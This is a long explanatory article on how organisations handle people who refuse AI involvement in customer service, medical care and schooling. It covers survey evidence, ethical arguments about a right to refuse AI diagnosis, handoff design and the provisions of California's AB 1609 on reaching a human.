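# How an AI should respond when the person it serves refuses AI involvement

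## Who refuses AI, and what they are refusing

People refuse AI involvement when they do not want an AI system to take part in their dealings with a company, hospital, school or public office. The system may be talking to the person, recording what they say, analysing their case or helping to decide it. Organisations now use such systems in services that people cannot easily avoid. Whoever builds or operates one has to decide how it recognises an objection, what it replies, and how the person reaches a human.

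A woman phones her energy supplier about a bill she thinks is wrong. When an AI voice agent answers and asks how it can help, she says, "I want a person."

A man sees his doctor about a long-standing illness. The doctor mentions that the clinic uses an *ambient scribe*, software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. The clinic also has a tool that suggests diagnoses and treatments using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The man says he does not want AI in his care.

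A fifteen-year-old's school has moved its maths practice onto an AI tutor, and her teacher tells the class to do the week's exercises with it. She types into the chat window that she does not want to use it, instead of answering the first question.

### The three parties

The caller, the patient and the student are each a *person served*, someone the AI deals with and who usually did not choose it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the AI to serve them, here the energy supplier, the clinic or the school. An outside developer often supplies the AI, but the deployer sets the instructions it works under in the conversation.

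Someone who opens a chatbot at home picks the tool, tells it what to do and can close the window without losing anything. The caller picked her energy supplier but not its voice agent, and if she hangs up, her bill is still wrong. The patient would have to find another doctor to avoid the AI. So it matters a great deal whether there is a *non-AI route*, meaning a way to get the same service without the AI function that the person refused. The deployer has reasons not to offer one freely, including cost. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) cites an estimate that a chatbot saves up to $0.70 per customer interaction.

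Choice may also change how well the AI serves people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of the 457 participants got the kind of conversation partner they had chosen and others did not. Eighty-eight had chosen a human but talked to an AI. The AI's advantage depended on people having chosen it. Emotional support differs greatly from a billing query, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who had no choice will be as satisfied as willing users.

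### Objections, refusals and scope

An *objection* is any sign, spoken, written or behavioural, that a person does not want AI involved. It can come after the AI is already in use. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, notes that patients may ask the doctor to switch the scribe off mid-visit, or may hesitate when discussing mental or sexual health. Hesitation is weak evidence of an objection, since people also hesitate over those subjects when no scribe is present.

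A *refusal* is an objection clear enough to act on without asking what the person meant. "I want a person" is a refusal. The *scope of a refusal* is the set of AI functions that the person rejects, such as conversation, recording, analysis or decision. The patient's statement is firm, but it leaves open what he wants the clinic to stop. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) discuss almost exactly his case in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*. They argue that it is very different from refusing a blood test, which is a single thing that the doctor either does or does not do. An LLM may be used at the same time in the notes, the literature search, the risk scores and the treatment options. They suggest that a closer comparison is a patient's interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in an operation. They advise the doctor to begin by asking what the patient understands by "LLM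 use" and which activities worry him.

Patients accept some uses of AI and refuse others. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health centre who had attended visits with an ambient scribe. About 63% were comfortable with the software writing a routine note, compared with 43% for AI-supported reasoning about treatment and 30% for diagnosis. 59% did not want the software's vendor to have their data, an objection a clinic could address while still using the scribe. The sample was small and highly educated, so the order of these figures is probably more reliable than their exact values. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* also found some respondents who opposed the technology whatever the circumstances.

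### What resembles an objection

A caller who swears at the voice agent because it read out the wrong balance is angry at a bad answer, and a correct one might be all she needs. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reported a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents. Respondents' most common top complaint was "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me", and some 85% said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Parloa has an obvious interest in the second finding, though that finding is consistent with the first.

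Anger can still turn into refusal. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. In the Parloa poll, more than half of respondents admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person" at it. Yelling "human" is an objection even when the caller is angry, but swearing alone doesn't show what has gone wrong.

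A caller who demands a supervisor wants someone with more authority, for instance the power to waive a charge. Customers made that demand of human clerks long before voice agents existed. When a caller makes it of a voice agent, she may also want to speak to a human, since the supervisor she has in mind is almost certainly a person. It is unclear from "get me your manager" whether she cares about the authority or the human.

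A patient might accept an AI diagnostic tool but turn down a drug it suggests. He would perhaps have turned the drug down if his doctor had suggested it, too. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* treats declining AI involvement and contesting an AI-mediated recommendation as separate entitlements; someone who contests a recommendation should be able to get clarification, human review or a further assessment. When the two are confused, a patient who questions one dose loses a tool he was content with, or a patient who wanted no AI at all gets a second answer from the same AI.

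### From objection to handoff

A system for detecting objections will make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is finding an objection where there is none, as when the voice agent transfers the swearing caller to a human though she only wanted the right balance. A *missed objection* is failing to recognise a real one, as when she says "I want a person" and the agent asks for her account number.

A *handoff* is the transfer of a person and their case from the AI to a human. In a *warm handoff*, the human receives the case before taking over, and the AI stays until they do, so the caller does not have to explain her bill twice or wait on a silent line. A common measure, the *containment rate*, is the share of conversations that end without a human taking part. A deployer that wants to save money wants a high rate, which gives it a reason to avoid handoffs of any kind. But the rate counts a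 caller who gives up and hangs up the same as one whose bill the AI corrected. Gartner warns service managers against chatbots that act as "containment traps".

Two more terms concern people whose refusal may not be legally binding. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. A patient with dementia may have capacity for some decisions but not others, or in the morning but not at night. *Dissent* is a sign of unwillingness from a person who may lack the capacity to give or withhold legal consent. Turning away from a screen can be dissent. The student's typed sentence may be too, because she is a minor.

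### How many people want a human

Large majorities of Americans say they want access to a person. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,122 US adults by Johns Hopkins University researchers in spring 2026. Of those surveyed, 79% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and 73% in government. Support crossed party lines and included people who use AI every day.

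The daily users' answers suggest that these numbers measure support for what the researchers describe as a right "to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm". Someone can want that right and still use AI happily most of the time. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) better separates wanting that right from wanting no AI, because it offered a middle option. Asked how they would want their medical scans read, even if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 81% of respondents chose a human and AI together, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. For scans, that 14% is a better guide to how many people might refuse AI than the 79% who want a right to a human in medical care.

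Customers also have mixed views of AI in customer service. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 87% thought it essential for companies that use generative AI to offer a way to reach a human agent, while 50% said the technology made their dealings easier. Customers unwilling to engage with AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds.

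Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In the survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about any use of AI in their care. About half the respondents were also asked whether a provider "should tell you" about each of six uses of AI. Around 80% said yes for diagnosis, scans and lab results, 72% for note-taking during a visit, and 56% for scheduling an appointment. These answers show what people think providers ought to do, which may differ from what they expect providers to do. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, but 46% were not sure, and people who don't know AI is being used can't object to it.

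Pew then asked "how much of a say" people thought they had over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Fifty-three percent said not too much or none, while 33% felt they had at least some. A follow-up question asked which of two statements came closer to their view (Pew Research Center, 2026, full questionnaire). Sixty-three percent chose "I'd like more say," and 21% said they were comfortable with the present amount. Neither statement mentioned refusing AI or waiting longer for an appointment without it, so a person could choose the first and still agree to every use the doctor proposed.

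Americans seem to be growing less willing to have AI involved in their medical care. In a January 2026 SSRS poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

### What people do when they have to choose

Nobody in these surveys had to wait for a human, so their stated preference for one does not show how people act when the human route is slower. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed than the polls.

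The largest test comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 67,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the agent told applicants this at the start. In the AI-led interviews, 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. Of those offered the choice, 78% chose the AI.

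An applicant who wants the job has a strong reason to stay on the line, so the 5% is better read as a minimum for how many were reluctant. The 78% may be skewed because, when applicants did not choose within a set time, the AI agent itself called them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives three possible reasons for the preference: convenience, since the AI was always available, perceived fairness and a more standardised interview. Still, the 78% is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people will avoid an AI whenever they can.

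Kagan and colleagues studied this choice in customer service, using online experiments where participants had to sit through some of the waits they picked. Participants who chose the live agent waited in a queue and were then certain to be helped. Those who chose the chatbot skipped the queue, but the bot had a known probability of failing, and if it failed, they had to queue for a human. If every stage takes 20 seconds and the bot succeeds three times in four, the live agent takes 40 seconds, 20 in the queue and 20 being served. The bot takes 20 seconds plus a one-in-four chance of 40 more, or 30 seconds on average. Someone who cared only about average time would choose the bot.

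Where the chatbot channel was faster on average, the share of participants choosing it fell 10 to 70 percentage points short of what time-saving alone would predict. Most of the shortfall remained when the channels had no labels and participants didn't know which one represented the chatbot. Labeling the channels lowered uptake by at most about 10 more points. When the two channels worked identically and differed only in whether a "chatbot" or a "live agent" came first, 49 of 100 participants chose the live agent.

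Much of what looks like dislike of AI is therefore dislike of a first stage that may fail and pass the customer on. The finding has limits, since the waits lasted seconds, the "chatbot" was a set of prompts to click, and aversion to the bot grew somewhat when real people staffed the live channel. Still, the caller who says "I want a person" may also have nothing against software and simply expect this conversation to be a waste of time. Her expectation would be reasonable, because in the same researchers' survey of 400 people about recent service contacts, chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests and live agents 79% to 87%.

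Outside the laboratory, people also report giving up time to reach a human. *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes research by Twilio, a communications software company, in which 83% of Australian consumers said they try to avoid AI agents. They spent an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds.

There is less evidence about patients, and their answer depends on what the clinic tells them. When Lawrence and colleagues gave their 103 patients a brief description of the ambient scribe, 81.6% consented to it, compared with 55.3% when the description included details of the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved. Temsah and colleagues say research is still needed on how many patients wish to decline LLM use, and why.

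## What a refusal entitles the person to

When the man with the long-standing illness says he does not want AI in his care, he may want the clinic to stop doing something, to do something else, or both. What the clinic owes him depends on which he wants and why he objects. Most of the published argument concerns medicine, but much of it also applies to the caller and the student.

### The argument for a right to withdraw

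In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons: the physician's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concern about how AI in health care will affect society. Their argument is a moral one and does not establish what the law grants.

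In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) describe a patient's right to withdraw from AI diagnostics but "not from the involvement of AI equipment altogether". The patient can insist that physicians alone make his diagnosis or treatment plan, but he cannot use this right to demand that the hospital avoid software entirely.

The argument from the physician's role rests on how a doctor explains a diagnosis, which Ploug and Holm call a moral act. The doctor has to judge how much the patient can take in, what he wants to know and where he is vulnerable, so that the patient can choose by his own values. Software that classifies scans better than a radiologist may still be unable to make these judgments. A patient might prefer a treatment that lets him keep working to one that adds some months of life, and might only discover this by talking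 it over.

That is a good reason to keep a doctor in the conversation, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of it, since a doctor can read an AI's suggestion and still talk with the patient. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of hospitals' patient advisory councils, who welcomed AI as an aid provided that the clinician made the final decision. The reason to keep AI out is stronger when the doctor merely passes on what the software recommends. Ploug and Holm point to ample evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of one's own judgement. Time pressure is one of its causes, so a patient whose doctor is rushed has more reason to refuse.

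As an example of bias, Ploug and Holm cite an algorithm that health systems widely used to choose patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Opacity makes such faults harder to spot, because patients can question a doctor's reasons but often cannot get any from the software. Stein and colleagues answer that most physicians cannot explain exactly how a CT scanner works either, and use it because it is reliable. That answer holds only if someone has measured the AI's reliability for patients like the one refusing it. Temsah and colleagues say that people from groups poorly represented in a model's data may have good reason to doubt it, and that refusing can be a rational response to missing evidence. Doctors have biases too, so a patient who refuses the AI still risks biased care.

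Ploug and Holm themselves came to regard refusal as a poor defence against error. A patient who refuses avoids a biased result but does not correct it, and loses whatever benefit the AI would have brought. They expect people to give up the right as that benefit grows. They prefer a right to a second opinion, which another AI system could provide if it were independent of the first, since the same model given the same data will repeat its mistake. This would help a patient who doubts a result, but not someone who wants no AI at all. They have not dropped the right to refuse, however. Holm (2024) still listed a right to "human only" care in slides for a talk.

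Unlike the other grounds for refusal, concern about society does not depend on the AI performing poorly. In their 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm call it the best justification for a right to diagnosis by physicians alone, because it protects the patient as a citizen with political views. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of AI, contains an argument of this kind about ambient scribes. If most patients refuse them, the argument goes, institutions will find it harder to claim efficiency gains and therefore to assign more patients to each clinician.

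Ploug and Holm restrict the grounds for refusal to concerns that satisfy conditions of "rationality and public reason", roughly reasons that other citizens could accept whatever their religion or ideology. A clinic would probably struggle to apply this, because somebody there would have to decide whether a patient's politics were reasonable. Clinics don't judge the beliefs of patients who refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons. Plain autonomy seems a better basis, since it lets the patient refuse without defending his reasons. But autonomy mainly covers what the clinic does to him and his data, and doesn't settle how much other people should spend on giving him an alternative.

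### Asking the clinic to stop, and asking for something else

Temsah and colleagues distinguish a *negative claim*, that the clinic not use AI on the patient or his data, from a *positive claim*, that it provide another service in the AI's place. They give negative claims considerable weight, particularly where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake. They consider positive claims harder to justify because meeting them takes the institution's staff, time and equipment.

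A patient who wants the scribe switched off is making a negative claim, which the doctor can meet by switching it off and doing some typing. The caller who says "I want a person" is making a positive claim, because she still needs help after the voice agent goes quiet. A school that takes the AI tutor away still owes the student some maths practice, even though her sentence sounds purely negative.

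The distinction works best for functions that a service can do without. If the AI does necessary work, somebody has to take it over. A hospital that switches off its scan-reading software and assigns no radiologist has met the negative claim but left the patient without a diagnosis. Temsah and colleagues deny that a refusal obliges an institution to maintain a "fully parallel non-AI infrastructure". That seems right, but finding a radiologist for one scan is a much smaller demand.

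They suggest six steps for a clinician whose patient says no to an LLM:

1. Establish the scope of the refusal and the concerns behind it.
2. Tell him whether an LLM materially contributes to his diagnosis, treatment recommendations, notes or anything else, and whether information that identifies him goes outside the institution.
3. Work out which uses the clinic can avoid without compromising safety or placing disproportionate demands on its resources.
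4. Explain the alternatives and their consequences, such as a slower review, a transfer to another pathway, or the lack of any equivalent service.
5. Document the discussion, his reasons, the uses he and the clinician have agreed to drop, and any limits.
6. Respect his preference where feasible, without assuming that it gives him a right to a fully parallel form of care.

Suppose the man is worried about companies holding his medical history. At the second step he learns that the diagnostic tool sends his record to an outside vendor, while the literature search uses only the name of his disease. He refuses the tool but doesn't mind the search. The doctor stops entering his details into it and spends longer going through his history herself.

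A clinic could use the third step to escape almost any request. Temsah and colleagues give no measure for "disproportionate", and the clinic that judges the burden would also bear it. Written reasons help a little, because the patient or an inspector can challenge them later. The fourth step also conflicts somewhat with the same paper's advice that refusal should not lead to "coercion, disadvantage, or denial or reduction of otherwise appropriate care", since a slower review is a disadvantage. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to ask what causes the delay. A delay follows from the refusal itself if a doctor needs an extra day to read a thick file, but it is a punishment if the clinic deliberately reviews refusers' files last.

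### Whether patients choose a clinician's tools

Many professionals think patients should not choose the tools used in their care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops with 31 people, including developers, pathologists, lawyers and patient representatives, about an AI system that checks cell samples for early signs of disease in the gullet. Participants noted that pathologists do not currently tell patients how they process slides. "The NHS is not designed for choice," one said of Britain's public health service, and the ethical and legal experts warned that offering a choice of methods could be unethical when resources are so limited.

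*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar argument from focus groups at the Texas Medical Center. A bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should switch sutures at a patient's request, even if the surgeon thinks the requested suture is the wrong choice. Some participants proposed notifying patients about AI without letting them opt out.

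This argument is persuasive for tools that only inform a doctor's thinking, and Temsah and colleagues agree that patients' claims over such tools are less clearly established than their claims over their bodies and data. It is much less persuasive for an AI scribe, which, unlike a suture, records the conversation and sends it to a company.

Stein and colleagues add that AI tools tend to prompt an action, whereas older tools supply information, that AI tools often can't be explained, and that institutions usually push them on clinicians who didn't request them. These differences are better reasons for telling patients about AI than for letting them refuse it. The advisory council members made a similar distinction in a short survey, averaging 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 5 on whether all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but 3.33 on whether patients should be able to opt out.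 However, in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a single-centre survey of other patients, most participants wanted the option to opt out.

Some defenders of AI tools argue that once a tool is standard practice, patients implicitly consent to it by seeking care. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* replies that a standard built on poor practice can't justify presuming consent. It cites a study which found that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models, and fewer than half of those hospitals evaluated them for bias. This reply would be much weaker if hospitals started evaluating their models.

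Participants in the British workshops thought it might be unethical if people who distrust AI had no option but to let it process their results. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Sometimes the deployer withholds an alternative that exists. According to Digital Rights Watch's *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026), a Melbourne clinic turns away patients who do not consent to its AI scribe. Doctors can write notes without one, so the campaign group has good reason to call this unacceptable.

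In other cases the alternative may disappear because people forget how to do the work. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a pilot survey on what ethical guidance for health professionals should contain. Of 42 respondents, 18 thought it essential that patients with capacity can reject AI in their care, nine thought it important, and two thought it not important. One respondent wondered what would happen "if AI scan reporting became normal and humans became deskilled", or were no longer available to report scans by hand. Another asked, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" A third wrote that nobody could use the right without a "suitable equally available option".

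The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, so the counts are weak evidence of public opinion, but the point about skills doesn't depend on them. Ploug and Holm cite a study in which primary care doctors reported losing clinical knowledge after they began using electronic medical records. If radiologists stop reading scans unaided, a patient who refuses AI in ten years may get a worse reading than he would today. A hospital that promises a non-AI route therefore has to keep its staff in practice before anyone asks for it, for instance by having them read some scans without help. Respondents to the pilot survey wanted clinicians to keep these skills anyway, in case the AI fails.

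### What a deployer can switch off

How much to tell people depends partly on whether they can refuse. Stein and colleagues propose three levels. *Disclosure*, for low-risk systems, is a written notice that requires no response. *Assent* means telling the person about the system and using it only if they agree. *Informed consent* adds a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives, and is reserved for high-risk systems and for medium-risk ones that would be dangerous to refuse. They put ambient scribes under assent, because a doctor can write the note instead without adding to the patient's risk. A patient with major depression who turns down a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy more effective may be worse off, so the chatbot calls for informed consent.

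The table applies the same questions to six functions, some of which a deployer can stop for one person much more easily than others.

| Function | Can the deployer switch it off for one person? | What that costs | What the person should be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes, if a human is available to take over | Staff time, and often a wait | That they are dealing with an AI, how to reach a human, and roughly how long that takes |
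| Recording | Yes | The clinician or agent has to take notes | What the system records, who keeps it, and that the service continues without it |
| Drafting a note | Yes | The clinician's time | That software drafts the note, who checks it, and whether the text leaves the organisation |
| Analysing a scan | Usually if the software is a separate program, perhaps not if it is part of the scanner | A radiologist's time, perhaps a slower report, and any finding that only the software would have caught | What the software does, whether a human also reads the scan, and which parts will run regardless |
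| Ranking a queue | Only partly: staff can place one person by hand, but the software still orders everyone else | Staff time, and the risk that an urgent case waits | That software affects the order, who can override it, and how staff will set their place if they refuse |
| Making a decision | Yes, if a human has the skill and authority to decide afresh | A reviewer's time, a slower decision, and possibly a less accurate one | Whether the AI decides or only recommends, who is responsible, and how to get a human decision |

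Recording and drafting have separate rows because a person may refuse one and accept the other. A patient who objects to a microphone in the room may not mind software tidying up what the doctor typed.

Refusal is harder to accommodate when AI ranks people in a queue, because each person's place depends on everyone else's. Suppose 40 chest scans are waiting and software moves the most suspicious to the front. If a patient refuses and his scan stays in order of arrival at number 30, a radiologist will read at least 29 others before it, even if it shows a tumour that might otherwise have been looked at first. He should know about this risk before he decides, and the hospital can reduce it by having a doctor judge his urgency from the referral letter.

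### A patient who refuses "any AI"

Suppose a woman with a persistent cough arrives for a chest scan and refuses any AI. The scanner's built-in image analysis software sharpens the raw image before anyone sees it, then marks spots that might be tumours. The hospital can hide the marks but can't turn off the sharpening. A physician in the Texas focus groups described much the same difficulty. The physician couldn't think of a way for users to turn off some models, and wondered whether a "conscientious objector" could still get care.

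Most of the refusals in the table are easy to honor. A receptionist can book the patient's next appointment instead of the automated phone line. Her doctor can leave the scribe off, so that it neither records the visit nor drafts the note. A radiologist can set her place in the queue from the referral letter, and her own doctor makes the treatment decisions.

For the scan, the radiologist can read the images with the AI's marks hidden and write the report herself. Staff have to hide the marks before she opens the images, because she can't forget a mark once she has seen it. The patient then has everything that Ploug and Holm's right covers, which is a diagnosis made by a physician. But the patient does not have what she asked for, because the AI will still sharpen the images. Somebody should tell her this before the scan, since it would be false to say that the AI was off.

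The next step depends on her reason for refusing. If she is worried about outside companies, the hospital can find out whether the scanner sends images to its manufacturer, and may be able to stop it. If she distrusts a computer's judgement, a radiologist working without the marks may be enough. If she opposes AI in medicine altogether, only another scanner, a different test or no scan will satisfy her. She can reasonably expect the hospital to book her onto an older scanner down the corridor, but not to buy one. If no other scanner is available, she can accept the sharpening or go without the scan, once her doctor has explained what an undiagnosed cough could turn out to be.

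Her doctor should go on treating her whichever she chooses. The record should say exactly what she agreed to, for example "built-in image processing accepted, no diagnostic software", so that she doesn't have to repeat the discussion in the next department. An emergency would be different, because a long discussion could delay urgent treatment. The case would also be different if the patient could not make the decision herself.

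### Longer waits and higher prices

Human service takes staff time, which somebody has to pay for. A deployer could spread the cost across everyone it serves, or it could make people who refuse AI wait longer or pay a fee. *Paywalling humans* (Packin, 2025) describes a trend, already under way, of turning human customer service into a premium product. Packin argues that the loss of human contact falls hardest on disadvantaged, elderly and disabled people, and she wants clear rules to keep human service affordable.

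Levesque (2024) calls the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal human treatment "analog privilege". The term covers hiring, parole and mortgages as well as customer service lines. If some people can already avoid AI because of who they are, charging for human service would extend that advantage to anyone with money and leave everyone else with AI.

There is a case for charging people who refuse the AI. Without a fee, customers who are happy with it subsidise those who refuse, and in a public health service other patients may wait longer. This argument is fair for a hotel's booking line but much weaker for the woman with the wrong energy bill, who would be paying her supplier to correct its own mistake. The cost of a refusal is also easy to overstate. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots resolved well under half of requests, so many people who ask for a human at the start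 would probably have needed one anyway. A patient who refuses because nobody has tested the software on people like him should not have to pay a fee for that lack of testing.

Waiting is harder to rule out, because a human can usually talk to only one caller at a time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review, says clinicians should respect a refusal where a reasonable alternative exists, "without creating unjustified delay or inferior care". That allows a justified delay. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* calls for a human-only review "without penalty", which also allows some waiting, as long as the wait isn't meant to deter people.

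One way to check whether a deployer penalises refusal is to compare people who refuse the AI with people who reach the same human for another reason. If a supplier puts callers whom its voice agent failed to help ahead of callers who refused the agent, it is penalising refusal. But a deployer can pass this test and still make refusal impractical. For example, a supplier might lay off most of its phone staff after installing the agent, so that everyone in the queue for a human waits an hour, whether or not they refused the agent.

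A fee is therefore hard to defend for services that people cannot avoid, such as energy, medical care or school. A moderate wait is easier to accept if the person knows about it beforehand and can safely wait that long. In a hospital, urgency should determine how soon a patient is seen, whether or not the patient has refused AI. Ploug and Holm mention that some places require insurers and other third-party payers to offer to cover second opinions for particular procedures. Health systems could fund human-only readings in the same way, which would spread the cost across everyone insured. Temsah and colleagues want safeguards against a "second-class" tier of care if refusing LLMs turns out to be associated with worse outcomes.

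## Laws that give people access to a human

Few laws entitle people to reach a human on request, and most of them cover a single industry or a single kind of decision. California's Assembly Bill 1609 (AB 1609) is broader. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A Californian with a wrong energy bill will usually be able to rely on it, but a patient who refuses an ambient scribe or a student who refuses her school's AI tutor will not.

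### Whom AB 1609 covers

AB 1609 applies to private businesses whose gross annual revenue across the United States exceeds $500 million. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which is Chapter 733 of the Statutes of 2026. The law applies whether or not a business uses a chatbot, despite its title, "Customer service chatbots", so a customer using a conventional phone menu can also ask for a human. A customer is a person whose account address is in California, wherever they are when they call. It is unclear whether someone who is only considering signing up counts, since they may not have an account.

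The law applies to large energy suppliers. GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent* lists Southern California Edison, Pacific Gas & Electric, Walgreens and Amazon among the companies subject to it. Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. Consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit files, are fully exempt, as are phone and chat lines meant only for employees or other businesses.

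AB 1609 also excludes services that customers don't pay for, and "services or parts of services" that have a free option with the chance to pay later. A person locked out of a free email account therefore has no right to a human under the law. Read literally, the exclusion might also apply to someone who pays for the premium version of an app that has a free one, though legislators probably meant to exclude only the free part.

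Hospitals have a very wide exemption, which covers their communications about patient care, appointments, referrals, insurance and billing. An earlier draft exempted only nonprofit general acute care hospitals, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. Someone who phones a hospital about a wrong bill now has a weaker claim to a human than someone who phones an energy supplier about one. That is hard to justify, since neither call involves medicine. The exemption does not cover health insurers, so a large insurer apparently has to put a customer through to a human even when the call is about a treatment it refused to cover.

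Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals and other health facilities that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters to tell those patients how to contact a human. The requirement doesn't apply to messages that a licensed professional has reviewed, and the law sets no deadline for the human to answer.

### What happens when a customer asks

A covered business must offer a simple way to request a human on every customer service channel during regular business hours. "Regular business hours" means ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week, so customers may be able to reach only the AI at night.

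A business meets this duty if customers can ask for a person through commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections or speech. They do not have to give a reason or let the AI try first. However, because the text lists these methods as alternatives, a business might comply by offering a keypad option, even if its voice agent ignored a caller who said "I want a person".

Once a customer has asked for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to one within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment, within one business day, when a human will contact her. The business appears to be free to choose between these. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an April version of the bill that would have let the customer choose between waiting on hold and booking an appointment.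 That version would also have required the business to estimate her wait and let her pick text, email or phone. The enacted law contains none of these provisions. A business that gave every caller an appointment for the next business day would apparently comply, and a customer who called on Friday afternoon might not speak to anyone until Monday.

Pharmacies can also choose to return the call within one business hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

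After the customer reaches a human, the business must also try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total, including queues for a transfer. These limits matter because the law does not require the first human to be able to solve her problem. Without them, a business could have a receptionist answer within 15 minutes and then leave the customer in the billing department's queue all afternoon.

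AB 1609 does not regulate what the AI does while the caller waits, so the AI could keep asking for her account number or trying to correct the bill, provided that a human arrives in time. A business that has no phone line on 1 January 2027 does not have to add one, as long as customers can promptly reach a human some other way. A business that sells online and already has a phone line must display the number clearly on its website. The law also forbids businesses from passing off a chatbot as a human.

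### Good faith and penalties

The good-faith standard applies to the time limits but not to the request feature. A supplier that removes the option to ask for a human breaks the law, even if it staffs its phones well, unless an emergency or something beyond its control caused the removal.

A business has made a good-faith effort to meet the time limits if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. Suppose a supplier hires enough staff to answer nearly all its forecast calls within ten minutes, but a billing error triples the number of calls and some people wait forty minutes. The supplier has probably complied. A supplier that lays off most of its phone staff, so that everyone waits an hour, would struggle to show that it had designed its service to meet a 15-minute limit.

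A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000, but the text does not define what counts as one violation. If every late connection counts, a company that failed a thousand callers could owe almost $10 million, or about 2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If a month of understaffing counts as one violation, the same company could owe at most $5,000 for its first, or 0.001% of revenue.

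Only a public prosecutor can enforce AB 1609. A caller who never reaches a human can report her supplier, but the law gives her no right to sue and no compensation. Whether a prosecutor acts on her report depends partly on money. In an estimate reproduced by CalMatters, the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the law to cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff for enforcement, and probably nothing if it brought no cases.

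Proving a violation may also be difficult. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the attorney general would have to rely on consumer complaints without verified data, because the March version of the bill did not require businesses to log or report response times. This concern applies even more strongly to the enacted law. Legislators dropped the March version's requirement that businesses keep a complaints process, as well as the call for tracking mechanisms in the bill's original statement of intent. Prosecutors could still seek a company's phone records, but they would first need a reason to investigate.

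### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, told SFGATE that he got the idea from waiting for hours on the phone with a pharmacy to get a prescription filled. His office announced in January 2026 that the bill would require a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or phone (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026).

The version of 19 March turned that announcement into detailed duties. Businesses would have had to provide human service from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day, with no hold longer than five minutes and no more than ten minutes on hold per call. Every large business selling online would have had to offer a phone line.

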